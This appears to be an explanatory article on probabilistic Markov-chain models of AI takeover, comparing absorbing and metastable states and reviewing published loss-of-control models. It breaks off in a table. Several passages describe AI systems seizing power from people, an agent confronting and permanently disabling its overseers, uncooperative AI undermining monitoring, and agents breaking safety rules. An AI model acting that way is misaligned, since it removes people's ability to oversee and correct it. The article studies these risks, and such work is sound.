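# Absorbing and metastable states in stochastic models of AI takeover

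## What are absorbing and metastable states, and how do they describe an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is an event or process in which artificial intelligence systems gain the power to direct civilization, against the wishes of the people who held it before. Researchers have built probabilistic models of how this might happen. Any such model also needs a rule for what happens after a takeover, including whether the chance that people ever regain control is zero or just small.

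Definitions used in policy work leave open whether people could regain control after an AI takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a taxonomy on this distinction, since a costly recovery calls for a response plan, while an impossible one leaves only prevention. Probability theory makes a matching distinction between a *metastable* state, which lasts a very long time but has a way out, and an *absorbing* state, which has none. Nobody has measured the chance of escape from AI control, so any number attached to it is an assumption.

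### States, rates and probabilities

Absorbing and metastable states are terms from the theory of Markov chains, which are models that move at random between states, with the chance of each move depending only on the present state. The simplest model of a takeover has two states. In human control (H), people can still set and revise the direction of civilization. In AI control (A), AI systems hold that power against people's wishes. (The research field called "AI control" instead studies how to keep untrusted AI systems in check.) The model can move from H to A, and the dispute is over whether it can also move back.

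Each arrow has a transition rate, which is the chance per unit of time of making that move, given that it has not happened yet. Statisticians who study survival call this a hazard rate. The takeover rate, from H to A, is λ, and the escape rate, from A back to H, is μ.

A rate is not yet a probability. Take λ = 0.001 per year, a value assumed here only for the arithmetic. Multiplying by 100 years suggests a 10% chance of takeover within a century, which is slightly too high, because the rate applies only in those futures where takeover has not already occurred. To correct for this, cut the century into *n* short steps. The chance of getting through one step without a takeover is about 1 − 0.1/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number raised to the power *n*. As the steps shrink, the result approaches e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The chance of at least one takeover is therefore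 about 9.5%. For any constant rate and any length of time T,

P(takeover by time T) = 1 − e^(−λT).

The correction hardly matters at low rates. But at an assumed λ of 0.02 per year, multiplying the rate by 100 years gives 2, which cannot be a probability, while the formula gives 86%.

The conversion also works in reverse. Ismam, a forum writer with an actuarial background, converted the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over a century, published in *The Precipice*, into yearly rates. Ord's one in thirty for engineered pandemics becomes 0.000339 per year if the danger is constant. Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI would become about 0.00105 per year if that danger were constant too, but Ismam assumed that it grows over time. When the rate changes, its total over the whole period replaces λT in the formula.

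Memorylessness, the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state, is a strong one. If μ is constant, the chance of escaping AI control in the next year is the same after a thousand years as after one. Ismam points out that a memoryless model of illness would miss the fact that people who have been ill for a long time are more likely to die than those who have just fallen ill, but could think of no existential risk for which this omission would matter much. That judgement is easier to accept for the arrival of a catastrophe than for a long period of AI control, during which the systems in charge might entrench themselves or start to lose control.

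There are two usual fixes. One is to let a rate depend on elapsed time. *A Bayesian multivariate spatial approach for illness-death survival models* (2022) does this by making the death rate of ill people depend partly on how long they were healthy beforehand. The other is to keep the Markov property and add states, for example by splitting A into "recent" and "entrenched" AI control, each with its own escape rate.

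### Absorbing and transient states

Insurers have used chains of this kind for decades. Pricing life insurance takes two states, alive and dead, and one transition, from alive to dead. Disability and long-term care insurance need more states. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) describes a common version with three states (healthy, disabled and dead). A healthy person can become disabled or die, and a disabled person can recover or die. The standard health, sickness and death model is the same chain with sickness in place of disability.

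Death is an absorbing state in this model, meaning that every exit rate is exactly zero. Health and sickness are transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good. A patient may alternate between them many times, but every stay carries some chance of death, so the patient eventually dies. Even an incurable illness is transient, because the patient leaves that state by dying.

Whether a state is transient depends on the rest of the chain. If death is removed from the model and the rates of falling ill and recovering stay above zero, the patient keeps returning to each condition forever, and the states are called recurrent. The same reasoning applies to the two-state model of takeover. If λ is positive and μ is exactly zero, A is absorbing and H is transient, so human control eventually ends permanently. If μ is also positive, however small, both states are recurrent. Changing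 μ from zero to almost zero therefore reclassifies both human control and AI control, but the effect on the probabilities over a given period has to be calculated separately.

An absorbing state can include internal change. AI control could take many forms, with different systems in charge, different treatment of people and even wars between AI factions. If arrows run among these forms but none leads back to H, the group as a whole is absorbing. Upheaval under AI rule is therefore not evidence that a return to H is possible. Some models assume from the start that there is no exit. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), for example, assumes that an AI agent that successfully confronts its overseers enters an absorbing state in which nobody can switch it off.

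### Metastable states and their two timescales

The idea of metastability comes from physics and chemistry. Water cooled carefully below its freezing point can stay liquid for a long time, then freeze abruptly once a large enough crystal has formed. *Emergence of metastability on the hyperbolic lattice* (Jacquier and Ruszel, 2025) lists supercooled liquids among the standard examples, together with magnets in an external magnetic field. Such a system looks settled over short periods but moves to a different condition over long ones. *Multi-scale metastable dynamics and the asymptotic stationary distribution of perturbed Markov chains* (Betz and Le Roux, 2014) gives the equivalent description for a Markov chain, which explores only a small subset of its states on short timescales and makes fast and rare transitions between such subsets on longer timescales.

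So there must be two timescales, a short one for moving within the subset and a long one for leaving it. An example in *Metastable Markov chains* (Landim, 2018) shows why the gap between them matters. Four cubic grids, each with N points along an edge, are arranged in a ring, and each touches each of its two neighbours at a single corner point. A walker waits about one unit of time at each point, then steps to a neighbouring point at random. It takes a time of order N² before the walker's position no longer depends on where it started, and a time of order N³ for the walker to reach a corner where two grids touch. If N is 1,000, these times are roughly a million and a billion units, ignoring constant factors.

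The walker's starting point stops mattering long before the walker reaches an exit, so it is about equally likely to arrive at either of the two corners. There it crosses back and forth a few times, too briefly to matter on the long timescale, and ends up deep in one of the two adjoining cubes, where the same sequence begins again. Nearly four billion positions can therefore be treated as four states, each with a constant exit rate. The memoryless assumption, which looked like a convenience in the insurance model, follows here from fast mixing. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Metastable Markov chains* (2017), adds that the process typically makes many unsuccessful attempts before it reaches a new region. Failed exits are therefore expected in a metastable state and do not show that it is absorbing.

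The reduction fails in Landim's counterexample, which replaces the cubes with lines of N points that meet at a common point. On a line, the walker takes a time of order N² both to spread out and to reach the far end. The time it takes to reach the junction therefore still depends on where it began, and no chain with one state per line describes its movements correctly.

The two-state model of takeover treats AI control as a single state, A, with no internal structure. A small exit rate μ means that exits from A are rare, but A is metastable only if the process inside it also settles into a pattern quickly compared with the wait for an exit. That process includes who holds which resources, how rival AI systems deal with one another, and how much room people have to act. If it settled quickly, a constant escape rate would be a fair summary. If AI control instead kept consolidating for as long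 as it lasted, a constant rate would be wrong even though escape was rare. There is no instance of A to observe, so the separation of timescales is a further assumption, and modellers who use a constant μ make it whether or not they mention it.

Betz and Le Roux also give a two-state example that shows how the two kinds of model are related. The chance of leaving each state depends on a parameter that can be made arbitrarily small. The chain keeps moving between the states as long as the parameter is positive, though less often as it shrinks, and at zero both states are absorbing. An absorbing model is in this sense the limit of a series of metastable ones, and even a state with an exit rate of one in a trillion per year counts as metastable.

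### What the states stand for in an AI takeover

Definitions of "takeover" vary. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word for cases in which AI systems actively seize power, and distinguishes three losses that could result. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people can no longer secure food, shelter, friendships and other parts of a good daily life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. State A corresponds to disenfranchisement, so people in it might be comfortable, and even richer than before. A human dictator ruling with AI's help would be a different case, since a human would still hold the power.

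Other accounts include a slower route. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control both AI systems actively undermining safeguards and people passively ceding control. On the passive route, institutions hand over decisions one by one, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds such forecasts rather unlikely, partly because they assume that people won't challenge the AI systems along the way. That objection affects how much the gradual route adds to λ, but not the meaning of A. A takeover rate can cover both sudden and gradual routes.

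A gradual loss of control makes it hard to say when H ends. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control exists at several levels rather than being all or nothing, and that one group can keep it while another loses it. They add that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Neither H nor A describes that case. The two-state model leaves out these distinctions and requires a threshold for when H ends.

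State A describes who holds power at present, while its exit rates show whether that can change. Putting the threshold at the point of no return would make A absorbing by definition and leave nothing to investigate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction, observing that a description of a state cannot by itself establish irreversibility, because similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another.

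Human extinction also needs its own state, E, because it is sometimes conflated with disempowerment. The forum post *Levels of Doom* objects that "doom" can mean either, and more formal work also blurs the two. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and Ortega (2025) distinguish a "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but not impossible to contain, from a "strict" one, which is permanent and ends in extinction. A world where people survive under unbreakable AI rule has no obvious place in that scheme. Gruetzemacher allows for such a world, noting that an irrecoverable loss of control will not always lead to extinction and could instead mean dystopia or marginalization.

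Human extinction and AI control over surviving people also need different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to varying degrees, so an argument for extinction must explain how every group would die. The permanence of extinction needs almost no argument, because nobody would be left to regain control. Whether AI control over survivors would be permanent is disputed, and modelers who merge the two states assume that it would be without examining the question.

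Bales notes that people who care whether humanity continues now make many important decisions, and that disenfranchisement removes this safeguard against extinction. The model therefore has an arrow from A to E, with extinction rate ε. Its structure is nearly the same as the insurance model's, with takeover in place of falling ill. It lacks only the direct arrow from H to E, for extinction without a prior takeover, which a fuller model would include.

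| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| λ | takeover rate | chance per year of moving from H to A, if it has not happened yet |
| μ | escape rate | chance per year of moving from A back to H, if AI control still holds |
| ε | extinction rate | chance per year of moving from A to human extinction, if AI control still holds |
| T | horizon | length of time over which one judges the outcome |

Once the model includes extinction (E), AI control (A) is absorbing only if μ, the rate at which people regain control, and ε, the rate at which they die out under AI control, are both exactly zero. If μ is zero but ε is not, A is transient and only E is absorbing. If regaining control is the only way out of A and μ is constant, the mean escape time, or average wait before A ends, is 1/μ. For example, an assumed escape rate of 0.0001 per year gives an average wait of 10,000 years.

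## How do existing models treat the loss of human control?

Most published models of AI takeover estimate how likely people are to lose control and stop there, so they don't need a rate of escape from AI control. Other models let civilization recover from disaster, but the disasters are collapses of industry and population, and no state in those models has AI systems in charge. None of the models below gives an estimated rate for a transition from AI control back to human control.

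Many existing models treat the loss of human control as either permanent or recoverable, on widely varying grounds. Some modelers define the loss as irreversible, and others leave out recovery to simplify the mathematics. Only a few give a reason to think recovery is impossible.

### Models that end with the catastrophe

Ismam posted the actuarial model of Toby Ord's estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 January 2023. It has one state for civilization as it is now and eleven for catastrophes, ranging from asteroid impact to unaligned AI. Civilization can move from its present state into any of the catastrophes but cannot leave them, which makes them absorbing states. Ismam presented this as a feature of existential risk in general and did not argue for it separately for each catastrophe. The justification comes from Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as one that destroys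 humanity's long-term potential, so a takeover that people later reversed would not count.

Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI already includes a judgement about whether people would recover, so it could be well below the probability that AI systems take control at all. A modeler who used it as the probability of takeover, and then added a transition from takeover back to human control, would count the possibility of recovery twice.

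Absorbing catastrophes are also competing risks, since the first to occur rules out the rest. Ismam put the total risk of catastrophe over a century at 17.8%, including a 0.095% chance that nuclear war is the catastrophe that occurs. Eliminating nuclear war would lower the total by only 0.082 percentage points, because some of the futures that avoid it would still have another catastrophe within the century.

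Ismam also calculated an expected time to catastrophe of 194.31 years. The first century, which Ord's estimates cover, contributes about 94 years to this average, and the period afterwards contributes about 100. For that later period, Ismam assumed that the AI risk stays constant and the climate risk drops to zero, because rates that keep doubling soon become implausibly high. If the AI risk also dropped to zero at year 100, the same calculation would give roughly 1,000 years.

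The published inputs also seem to contain an error. Ismam's table has AI risk doubling every five years from a starting rate of 0.00000714 per year. That would bring the total hazard over the century to about 54, making catastrophe all but certain, whereas Ord's estimate was one in ten. The starting rate does fit Ord's estimate if the risk doubles every ten years, which also reproduces the 194.31 years. A five-year doubling fitted to the same one in ten would give about 148 years. Both figures measure the time until the catastrophe begins, so neither forecasts how long AI control would last.

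Three papers from October and November 2026 study how fast companies and governments should let AI advance, and they too treat loss of control as a hazard that ends the model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines its catastrophe as "an irreversible loss of human control over AI" and gives it a monthly rate with two parts. State hazard comes from existing AI models and adds up each month they remain in use. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, because nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave. Pausing development stops the step hazard but not the state hazard.

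*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) both assume that development at full speed carries a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, over the "takeoff", the period in which AI overtakes the best human experts. This gives a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39)). *Agreements Have a Clock* places three quarters of this hazard in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. A year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. If that reduction applied to the whole takeoff, and the delay carried no risk of its own, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39%. These are calibrated assumptions, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

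These papers therefore model the takeover rate in detail but include no escape rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also implicitly makes human control absorbing once the takeoff is complete. It counts hazard only during the takeoff and sets the takeover rate to zero afterward, on the view that the danger has then ended, for example because highly capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. That is a strong assumption over a long horizon. If a residual hazard of 0.001 per year remained (a value assumed here for illustration), the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 91% over the next thousand years.

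The decision model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* likewise treats both shutdown and takeover as final. At each step, the human overseers may permanently shut the agent down, and the agent may confront them first, which always succeeds. The paper explicitly leaves out failed takeovers "to keep the analysis simple". This is reasonable in a study of when an agent would choose confrontation, but the model provides no evidence about what people could do after a takeover.

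### Barriers that limit the harm

A quantitative risk assessment posted in June 2026 covers what happens after people lose control. It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which the central dangerous event is the loss of human control over advanced AI. Causes are on the left and consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides.

The assessment covers six threats, including deceptive AI systems, power-seeking and deliberate misuse. Each threat has a starting probability, and each barrier against it has some chance of failing when needed. The assessment multiplies these probabilities to get the chance of losing control through each threat, then adds the six results. A simulation with 1,000 runs, which drew its inputs from ranges based on expert estimates, gave a median probability of 12.8% for losing control by 2070. Ninety percent of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

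That range is narrower than the evidence justifies. The simulation drew each input independently, so high and low values tended to cancel out. Moving all six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges together gave 8.2%, and moving them all to the top gave 17.9%. No range of this kind accounts for the possibility that the diagram's structure is wrong.

The right side of the diagram has six consequences. One is an irreversible lock-in of non-human values, and another combines human marginalization, disempowerment and extinction, which the three-state model separates. Barriers such as emergency shutdown and the isolation of AI systems can prevent a loss of control from leading to these harms. Each barrier either works or fails, typically with a 40% to 80% chance of failure. A successful worldwide shutdown would presumably return control to people, but the diagram has no state for this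 and treats the shutdown only as removing some of the harm.

The diagram also leaves out time, because it gives each barrier one chance, whereas an escape rate describes a chance that recurs for as long as AI control lasts. The difference can be large. If, for illustration, each attempt to regain control had a 60% chance of failing and people could make one independent attempt per decade, all ten attempts in a century would fail only 0.6% of the time. The attempts might well not be independent, since a ruling AI system could close off each method after its first use, but a single-trial model cannot represent repeated attempts of either kind.

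The assessment also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which mostly reflects how unlikely the loss of control is in its model. It presents the low score as a sign that mitigation would usually work once people had lost control, but the formula does not support this. It multiplies each consequence's severity by its overall probability, which already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing the score by 12.8% to remove that factor gives about 14.5, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds together the severities of several consequences.

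### Control as a changing share of AI labour

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model in 2026 that tracks the labour used to build new AI systems. Cooperative labour supports human oversight, uncooperative labour undermines it, and each tends to produce successors of its own kind. Human labour stays fixed, so its share of the total shrinks as AI labour grows. No single takeover event occurs in the model. The model is deterministic, so its starting values and equations fix the whole path.

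In the central run of EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles near 25%. It passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as the threshold for high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AI labour draws level with human labour. Cooperative developers, human or AI, sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Halving the leakage from AI developers keeps the share below 10%, but EleutherAI stresses that slightly worse assumptions lead to a full takeover. When the group sampled seven uncertain inputs at once, 35% of the runs stayed below the threshold.

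The equations make it possible to check whether a full takeover could ever reverse. Write q for the uncooperative share, F for all new production of AI labour and F_u for the uncooperative part of it. The share changes according to

q′ = γ(F_u/F − q),

where γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. The share is always moving towards the uncooperative fraction of new production.

Suppose that q is 1, no human or cooperative labour remains, and the stocks of monitoring and repair work are empty. In the model, cooperative production comes only from cooperative labour, human labour, and uncooperative labour that repairs have redirected. All three are zero, so F_u/F is 1 and q′ = γ(1 − 1) = 0. Monitoring cannot restart, because only humans and cooperative systems produce it. The model therefore stays at full dominance forever.

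In a run that begins with human labour, the human share shrinks in proportion to the growth of AI labour, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. If q were 1 while some human labour remained, cooperative production would start again. Leaving monitoring aside, at the central leakage rate of 6.2%, a small remnant of cooperative labour would grow back if uncooperative labour reproduced itself less than about 94% as effectively as cooperative labour. EleutherAI's central assumption is that the two reproduce equally well, in which case the remnant shrinks.

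Full dominance is permanent in the model only because leakage is assumed to run one way. EleutherAI's reason for this assumption is that neglect during development tends to erode cooperativeness, while mistakes are unlikely to strengthen it. That seems plausible as a description of the usual direction. But if uncooperative systems produced even a little cooperative labour by accident, cooperative production at full dominance would be above zero, and the model could leave that point. It might still settle at 99% uncooperative, which would hardly restore human control.

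EleutherAI also warns that the model is unreliable when the uncooperative share is high. The model leaves out open conflict between the two kinds of AI labour, limits on how much misbehaviour the cooperative side could suppress, and the possibility that people would respond to a visible problem by moving resources from expansion to safety. The group does not consider a high, stable share meaningfully different from complete dominance. The only state the model cannot leave is therefore in the range where its developers trust it least.

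The model is deterministic, so it has no escape rate. An exploratory version came closer to having one by letting leakage and self-propagation vary over time. The proportion of runs below the 10% threshold fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the variation. EleutherAI's explanation is that a temporary increase in cooperation adds little safety, while temporary uncooperative dominance could lead to a permanent loss of control. The second part of that explanation relies on an absorbing state that the group says its model cannot represent well.

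### Reversible misbehaviour and irreversible acts

Some models of individual AI agents include both states that an agent can leave and a state that it cannot. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a manuscript by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), does this for agents that firms trust with consequential actions, such as trading or making payments. An agent switches between a benign regime and a violating one, with positive rates in both directions. Separately, a catastrophe can occur at a constant hazard rate Λ, and the agent never leaves that state. The probability of catastrophe by time T is therefore 1 − e^(−ΛT).

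Nagaraj and Lee argue for this division. A trading agent's drift towards its risk limit takes time, so a fast enough monitor can stop the agent and restore its earlier position. An executed trade or a sent payment takes effect at once, so a monitor that reacts to events has no time to intervene. They conclude that extra monitoring cannot change Λ and that only measures taken beforehand can, such as removing the agent's ability to send payments. They acknowledge that if settlement is delayed, people can cancel an order before it becomes final, which makes the catastrophe partly controllable.

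The result depends on assumptions that Nagaraj and Lee state openly. The basic version assumes that Λ is the same in both regimes, so a misbehaving agent is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than a well-behaved one, and ending a violation early does not reduce the risk. A second version lets Λ depend on the regime, but the conclusion then holds only if monitoring does not affect which regime the agent is in. That is hard to accept for real systems, where a large part of the purpose of monitoring is to stop misbehaviour early.

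The argument also does not carry over easily to a takeover. A completed payment is final whatever anyone does next, and the people who lost the money still run the bank. AI systems that took over would have to maintain their control, possibly against people who wanted to end it. A takeover could include irreversible acts, such as human extinction, but the resulting distribution of power would not necessarily be permanent.

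*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a smaller chain to predict when an AI agent will break a safety rule during a task. The agent moves through five levels of risk, which can only rise, and the last level, "violated", is absorbing. Under the standard calculation for absorbing chains, every agent that runs unsupervised for long enough has a 100% chance of a violation. The paper attributes this to the rule that risk never falls, but the result doesn't require that rule. Given unlimited time, a violation would still be certain if risk could also fall, just as patients in the insurance model eventually die however often they recover.

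Probabilities over short periods are more informative than those over unlimited time, which don't distinguish agents at the "mild" level from those at the "critical" level. Within five steps, a mild agent has a 46.3% chance of a violation, compared with 29.5% for a critical one, because mild agents have a 13% chance per step of jumping directly to a violation.

Reliability engineers often include a repair state in their models of machines, and Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, does the same for workflows that use AI. Repair is a natural assumption for machines because an engineer outside the machine has the authority to fix it. After an AI takeover, nobody would automatically be in that position.

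### Models in which civilization recovers

Models of civilizational collapse often allow a return to earlier states. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the usual focus on whether humanity would recover from a disaster. It examines whether humanity would eventually settle other star systems, perhaps after several collapses. In the simplest version of its model, civilization can fall from its present "time of perils" to industrial, preindustrial or bare-survival conditions and then recover. The only absorbing states are extinction and interstellar civilization, and the post treats the latter as secure.

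In a second version, the odds worsen with each collapse because every civilization uses up the most accessible coal, phosphorus and other resources. This version gives the Markov chain memory by adding a separate set of states for each number of past collapses. The author later built a calculator for the simplest version. One early set of inputs, which the author warned against taking too seriously, gave a 52% chance of becoming interstellar from the present and 23% from a preindustrial world. On those numbers, a fall to preindustrial conditions would lower the chance by 29 percentage points, which is 56% of the loss from extinction.

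The post gives misaligned AI no state of its own and mentions it as an example of something "equally bad to extinction". An unrecoverable dystopia is likewise just one of the ways in which humanity fails to reach the stars. The treatment of AI is deliberately crude, partly because many readers would have better estimates of their own to insert. As a result, people in this model can rebuild after a nuclear war but can never recover from an AI takeover, and the post offers no argument for the difference.

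Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, treat collapse as temporary. They simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years, in yearly steps. Civilization collapses when its resources run out or a random hazard strikes. Some of its technology survives, and after a dormant period civilization restarts with part of its original resources. In the scenario with the highest hazard, "Sword of Damocles", each active year has a 0.5% chance of a hazard striking, 40% of technology survives, and the dormant period lasts about 50 years. Across the ten scenarios, civilization is active 38% to 100% of the time.

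Blanco and colleagues include AI misalignment among the dangers in their random hazard. Every collapse in their model leads to a recovery, including one caused by misaligned AI. They describe their values for collapse and recovery as internally consistent assumptions with no basis in observation, and the 50-year dormant period is not an estimate of how long people would need to escape AI control. The survivors in the simulation face damaged infrastructure and depleted resources, but no capable opponent with an interest in keeping them from rebuilding. The dormant period is also not memoryless, since recovery is close after 49 years.

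A catastrophe from misaligned AI is thus as final as extinction in one model of civilization and a temporary setback in the other. Neither modeling choice is based on an analysis of what AI systems would do once they held power.

| Model | Is there a way back? | Grounds for the choice | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismam's chain (2023) | No | Ord's definition of existential catastrophe | 17.8% total risk in a century |
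| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | No | Definition | None measured |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | No, and human control is safe after takeoff | Assumption | 75% during takeoff |
| *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* | No, from either takeover or shutdown | Simplification | None |
| Bow-tie assessment (June 2026) | No recovery state, but barriers limit harm | Not discussed | 12.8% by 2070 |
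| EleutherAI | Not from exact full dominance | One-way leakage, with a reason given | About 25% uncooperative |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Yes from violations, no from catastrophe | Argument from acts that take effect at once | 1 − e^(−ΛT) |
| *SafetyDrift* | No | Built into the chain | 46.3% in five steps from "mild" |
| *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* | Yes from collapse, no from misaligned AI | Assumption | 52% chance of becoming interstellar |
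| Blanco and colleagues | Always | Assumption | Active 38% to 100% of the time |

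## How does a small escape rate change the long-run probabilities?

The escape rate is unknown, so these results use assumed values. A small escape rate hardly changes the probability of AI control within a century. Over millions of years, it can cut that probability from near certainty to about 1% or leave it near certainty, depending on how quickly people would lose control again after regaining it.

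### The two-state solution

Let p(t) be the probability that AI systems are in control at time t, given that people are in control at time 0. This probability rises as futures under human control move to AI control, and falls as futures under AI control move back. The first flow is the takeover rate times the probability of human control, λ(1 − p). The second is the escape rate times the probability of AI control, μp. The net rate of change is therefore

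p′(t) = λ(1 − p) − μp = λ − (λ + μ)p.

Mateos (2016), in *Continuous-time Markov Chains*, a set of lecture slides, solves this equation for a general chain with two states. The two flows balance when p equals λ/(λ + μ). Before that point, the gap between p and its balanced value shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap itself, so it decays exponentially, at rate λ + μ. The gap starts at λ/(λ + μ), because p starts at zero. The solution is

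P(A at time t) = [λ/(λ + μ)] × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t)).

The fraction in front is the long-run share, which is both the probability of AI control at a very late date and the proportion of all time spent under AI control. The second factor rises from 0 to 1 and shows how quickly the chain approaches that share. In Mateos's numerical example, the rates are 3 and 1 per unit of time, which gives the second state a long-run share of 75%. After one unit of time, the starting state makes little difference, since the probability of being in the second state is 73.6% for a chain that began in the first state and 75.5% for one that began in the second.

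If μ is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−λt), which tends to 1. If μ is above zero, the probability levels off at λ/(λ + μ), which is less than 1. In both models, 1 − e^(−λt) is the chance that at least one takeover has happened by time t. The escape rate does not affect that chance, only the chance that AI systems are in control at time t.

### Frequent takeovers hide the escape rate

This example uses the earlier takeover rate, λ = 0.001 per year, and an escape rate of μ = 10⁻⁶ per year, so the mean escape time is a million years. After 100 years, the probability of AI control is about 9.5% in both models. The probabilities differ by only about five in a million, because the models give different outcomes only if a takeover and then an escape both happen within those 100 years. The chance of that is roughly λμt²/2, which grows with the square of the time t.

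In the long run, the probability of AI control is 100% in the absorbing model and 99.9% in the metastable one. In the metastable model, people hold control for an average of 1,000 years, then AI systems hold it for an average of a million years, and the cycle repeats. AI systems are therefore in control for an average of a million of every 1,001,000 years. Escape is certain eventually, but it makes little difference to who is in control at any late date, because people would soon lose control again.

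The models differ much more in total years under human control than in the probability of AI control. Over a billion years, the absorbing model gives an average of 1,000 years under human control, all at the start. The metastable model gives about a million, in roughly a thousand separate periods. Both totals are small fractions of a billion, so the thousandfold difference between them barely changes the probability of AI control.

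Reliability engineers use the same formula for machines, with failure in place of takeover and repair in place of escape. Apostolakis (2007), in *RPRA 4. Availability*, gives the example of a system that needs one component and at least one of two others. The first component fails after 800 hours on average, and each of the other two after 600. Without repairs, the chance that the system still works after a 720-hour month is 20.8%. If repairs start at once and take an average of 8 hours for the first component and 15 for each of the others, the system works 98.9% of the time.

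Repair has such a large effect here because it is 40 to 100 times faster than failure. In the takeover example, escape is a thousand times slower than takeover, so adding it changes the long-run probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. Apostolakis also approximates the share of time that a machine component is down as its failure rate times its average repair time, or λ/μ in the notation used here. This approximation works when the result is below about 0.1. In the takeover example, λ/μ is 1,000, which cannot be a probability, but the share of time under human control is close to μ/λ, or 0.1%.

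### Why the order of limits matters

Whether we can safely treat an absorbing state as a metastable state with a negligible escape rate depends on the quantity we are calculating and on whether we let the escape rate go to zero before or after time goes to infinity.

If escape at rate μ is the only way out of AI control, the chance that people regain control at least once within t years of a takeover is 1 − e^(−μt). This chance goes to 0 as μ shrinks for any fixed t, but to 1 as t grows for any fixed μ above zero, so the order of the limits matters. Letting μ go to zero first describes a process that never leaves AI control, while fixing μ and letting t grow describes one that keeps leaving it indefinitely. If μ shrinks while t grows so that μt approaches a fixed positive number c, the chance approaches 1 − e^(−c), which lies between 0 and 1.

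Whether AI control is better described as absorbing or temporary depends on μt, the escape rate multiplied by the elapsed time. With the assumed escape rate of 10⁻⁶ per year, the chance that people have regained control at least once is 0.1% after a thousand years, 63% after a million and 99.995% after ten million. AI control is therefore effectively absorbing over a thousand years but clearly temporary over ten million.

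By contrast, the probability of AI control at time t has the same limit whether μ shrinks to zero first or time grows first, as long as λ stays fixed above zero. If μ shrinks first, the probability becomes 1 − e^(−λt), which tends to 1 as time grows. If time grows first, it becomes λ/(λ + μ), which tends to 1 as μ shrinks. The order matters only if λ shrinks too. Suppose the two rates are always equal. If both shrink to zero first, people keep control forever and the probability of AI control is 0. If time grows first, it is 50%, however small the rates are.

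Abola, Biganda and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed Markov Chains and Information Networks*, prove a general result of this kind for the type of model behind PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. In PageRank, an imaginary user follows links at random but occasionally jumps to a page chosen without regard to links. If the web consists of several groups of pages with no links between them, a user who never jumps stays in one group forever. Occasional jumps eventually take the user to every group, and the long-run probability of being on each page no longer depends on the starting page.

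Abola and colleagues let the chance of a jump shrink while the number of steps grows, and find that the product of the two determines the outcome. The user's location still depends on the starting group if the product goes to zero, but not if it grows without limit. If the product approaches a fixed number c, the result is a mixture of these two outcomes, with weight e^(−c) on the one that depends on the starting group and 1 − e^(−c) on the other. When the web has only one group that a user cannot leave by following links, the order of the limits makes no difference. The takeover model with a fixed λ is like this last case, because AI control is the only state the process cannot leave when μ is zero.

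A very small exit rate also makes the long-run share hard to estimate by simulation. Betz and Le Roux warn that recording how much time a simulation spends in each state fails for metastable chains when the exit rates are small. A run has to last much longer than the longest typical wait before the recorded shares are close to the long-run ones. With the rates assumed above, about 99 in 100 simulations of the first 10,000 years would contain no escape. A modeler who looked only at those runs could not tell the metastable model from the absorbing one.

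### When the takeover rate falls

The first example assumes that people face the same yearly danger of takeover forever. Some modelers expect the danger to pass. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for example, sets the hazard to zero once the takeoff is over. A less extreme assumption is that λ stays at 0.001 per year for 1,000 years and then drops to 10⁻⁸ per year, while the escape rate remains 10⁻⁶ throughout.

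By year 1,000, the probability of AI control is about 63% in both models. From then on, the chain heads for a new long-run share, L = 10⁻⁸/(10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶), which is just under 1%. If P is the probability at year 1,000, then s years later it is

L + (P − L) × e^(−(λ + μ)s),

with λ now at its lower value. In the absorbing model, μ is zero and L is 1.

| Years after the takeover rate falls | AI control, absorbing model (μ = 0) | AI control, metastable model (μ = 10⁻⁶) |
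|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
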